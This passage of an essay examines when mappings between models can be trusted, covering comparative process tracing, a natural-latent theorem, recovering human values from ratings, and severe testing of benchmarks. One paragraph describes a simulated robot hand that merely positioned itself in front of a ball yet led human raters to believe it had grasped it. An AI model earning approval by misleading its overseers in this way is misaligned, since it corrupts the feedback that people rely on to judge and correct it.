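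Steel answers that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers hadn't found that it did so in mice. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes it. Researchers couldn't ethically test the poison on people, so they compared the steps by which each species metabolises it. Mice neutralise it very effectively in the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans don't. In rat liver cells, a product of the poison binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation, and researchers saw the same mutation in human cells in a dish. They concluded that rats were the better guide to the poison's effect on humans.

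The researchers did not have to trace every step in people. Steel recommends comparing the steps where the species are likely to differ, especially late ones that any effect must pass through. Any earlier difference that matters will show up there. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls this the best account of such inferences so far, but suggests that some inferences may not need it.

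Khosrowi objects that the approach is less useful for predicting what has not yet happened. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do so in another. People there might use the nets for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, officials cannot learn from a survey of existing behaviour how people will use them. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net, but warns that their answers may be unreliable.

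Steel's approach works for some steps in the search for a mapping. To translate words without a dictionary, the two bodies of text must be similar enough to give clouds of similar shape, the first rough dictionary must contain enough correct pairs, and the later rounds must improve it. Without a key, a user can compare the texts and the clouds, and can notice a lopsided cloud like the Japanese one. But VecMap failed on distant languages because its first dictionary was too poor, and measuring how poor it is requires a real dictionary, so the user can't check the late step that matters most.

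However, an agent can fully check one important condition, which is that an exact match between a new model and an old one is unique. If two different mappings both match the models exactly, applying one forwards and the other backwards relabels the new model's states without changing anything the method can observe, so the new model has a symmetry. A model with no symmetry therefore has at most one exact match. In the three rooms, an agent could discover from the new model alone that swapping states 1 and 3 changes nothing, and would know not to trust a perfect score. If the door sticks only in the new model, the old one is still symmetrical, and the agent can get the same warning by checking that one.

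This avoids the circularity because it requires no knowledge of which states match. But it can't show that the correct mapping is the one that fits best. On the radiology images, the search found wrong maps that scored higher than maps fitted to the true pairs. The best-scoring map would still have been wrong even if neither set of vectors had any symmetry. Steel's approach relies on important differences having an effect at some step that researchers can observe, and here the only observable effect favored the wrong maps.

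### What a proof requires

A user who has a suitable theorem does not need a score, because the theorem guarantees the answer whenever its premises are true. Locatello and colleagues' result on disentanglement shows that some premises are unavoidable, so the theorem's value depends on whether the user can check its premises in the target.

Consider Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about when one agent's concept is a function of another's. Call the agents Alice and Bob, their concepts Λ_A and Λ_B, and the two sets of observations that both predict X₁ and X₂. The three premises are then:

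- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's concept explains all of the dependence between the observations, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Alice can work out her concept from either set of observations alone, so H(Λ_A | X₁) = H(Λ_A | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

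Wentworth and Lorell call a concept that satisfies the last two a *natural latent*. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, because Bob's concept must capture everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and Alice's concept is something they have in common. The converse also holds, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his concept. Alice can therefore be sure of translating every possible Bob's concept into hers only if she can determine hers from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

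The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and her concept is whether the first batch came up mostly heads. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, which is the redundancy error. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most twice that uncertainty about Carol's concept, or about 0.12 bits. A yes-or-no concept has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so the guarantee is empty once the redundancy error reaches half a bit.

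An agent in an ontological crisis is well placed to check these premises because it has both models. It can compare their predictions, test whether its old concept can be read from each set of observations, and test whether the new model's states explain the dependence between the sets. The first premise requires the two models to agree only about X₁ and X₂. The old model may have been right about those, even though an agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better.

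If the premises hold, the agent doesn't need to search for a mapping, and it has more assurance than any benchmark score could give. It can take a state of the new model, have the model predict X₁, and use the prediction as the value of the old concept. For example, if a new theory of physics predicts what a thermometer in one corner will show, the predicted reading is the old temperature.

The theorem applies only to concepts that the observations already determine twice over. Many everyday concepts may come close to this. But an observer can't tell from camera footage whether someone has replaced a diamond with a perfect copy, and the agent can't tell from anything it observes in the three rooms which end it is at. The redundancy condition fails in both cases, so the theorem gives no guarantee where one would be most useful. Wentworth and Lorell also leave open which parts of the world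 have natural latents and which words refer to them.

Other theorems rely on premises that are harder to check. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies when a person's values can be recovered from their ratings of an AI system, even if they misjudge what the system did. It assumes that the person values a course of events as the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it, and that the researchers know which features the person believes were present. The ratings then determine the person's values up to some ambiguity, which disappears if the believed features vary enough.

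In one real case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching a video sometimes thought it had done so when it was only in front of the ball. Suppose a viewer values grasping at 1 and being near the ball at 0, and gives such a video a rating of 1. Researchers who know what the viewer believed can conclude that grasping and nearness together are worth 1, and they could separate the two with a second video in which the hand is plainly near the ball but not grasping it. Researchers who assume that the viewer saw what really happened will wrongly conclude that nearness is worth 1, and they could not detect the error from that rating alone.

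Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features they care about. They therefore prove that a broader model works as well if it can represent everything the true one can, and they suggest building one from a large AI model. This premise is weaker, but a user would still have to find out whether it was true. It can also be easy to overlook that a premise is false. When Gamella and colleagues tested methods on their light tunnel, camera noise violated a premise of one of them.

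### Tests that could have exposed a flaw

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives a weaker version, in which passing a test is poor evidence if the test was "practically incapable of finding flaws". It discusses Bowers and colleagues' complaint that researchers who compare neural networks with human minds seldom test their claims severely, even though a network with many adjustable parameters may solve the same task in several ways.

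By this standard, a benchmark can severely test the claim that a method works on the benchmark's own family, but not the claim that a particular mapping is right in a target use, because the method would have got the same score if that mapping were wrong. Some people conclude that benchmarks can only rule methods out.

The first half of this claim is a little too strong. The adversarial method for word translation failed on English and Finnish but works well on English and Spanish, so its failure refuted only the claim that it works for language pairs in general. Failing a benchmark counts against using a method elsewhere only if the benchmark was no harder than that use. This is often true, since many benchmarks make success easier, but even the best possible method fails half the time in the plain three rooms.

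The second half is also too strong, because some tests could expose a method that works for the wrong reason. Suppose a method has an even chance of relying on a convenient feature of the data, such as variance that rises along the causal arrows. Suppose also that it passes every test if it doesn't rely on that feature, but otherwise passes only when the feature is present.

| Tests passed | Chance that a method relying on the convenience would pass | Chance that this method doesn't rely on it |
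|---|---|---|
| One ordinary family, 90% likely to contain the convenience | 90% | 53% |
| Ten such families, chosen independently | 35% | 74% |
| Three families built to exclude it, each 20% likely to contain it anyway | 0.8% | 99% |

Varied tests therefore add support, and tests designed to make the method fail add far more. The invented figures overstate the support from the ordinary families, because researchers copy one another's generators and ten published benchmarks may all share the same convenience. The tests in the last row have a different weakness, because their designers can exclude only the conveniences they have thought of. Christiano and colleagues' game of imagined worst cases can help designers think of more, since the breaker can use a counterexample without building it.

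*Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* (2013) argues that high-level scientific theories cannot be severely tested. The claim that a method finds the right mapping wherever one exists is about as broad as such a theory, and no set of tests will come close to covering it. It is much easier to severely test a narrower claim, such as that the method can match photographs with short captions given 40,000 of each. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends similar restraint in interpreting AI tests in general. A good score on a set of maths problems may show that a model can do well on maths tests without showing that it can reason more broadly.

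Past target uses provide the most relevant evidence if their answers eventually become known, because each is then the right kind of trial for the 3/n rule. Weather forecasting, one of Freiesleben and Zezulka's case studies, builds up such a record easily because the weather shows whether each forecast was right. Mappings have almost no such record. The tripod tablet confirmed Ventris's reading of Linear B, but that was one success, and a person produced the reading.

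The nearest substitute is the record of other researchers trying a method on problems that its developers hadn't tested, and that record is poor. Two word-translation methods failed on languages outside their original tests, NOTEARS failed after a change of units, and vec2vec's average run did much worse than its published results. But the record probably makes the methods look less reliable than they are, because critics look for problems on which they expect a method to fail, and a second success is less interesting to publish.

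Researchers could keep a fairer record by predicting a method's score on a new collection before anyone compiles the answer key, then publishing the result whatever it is.
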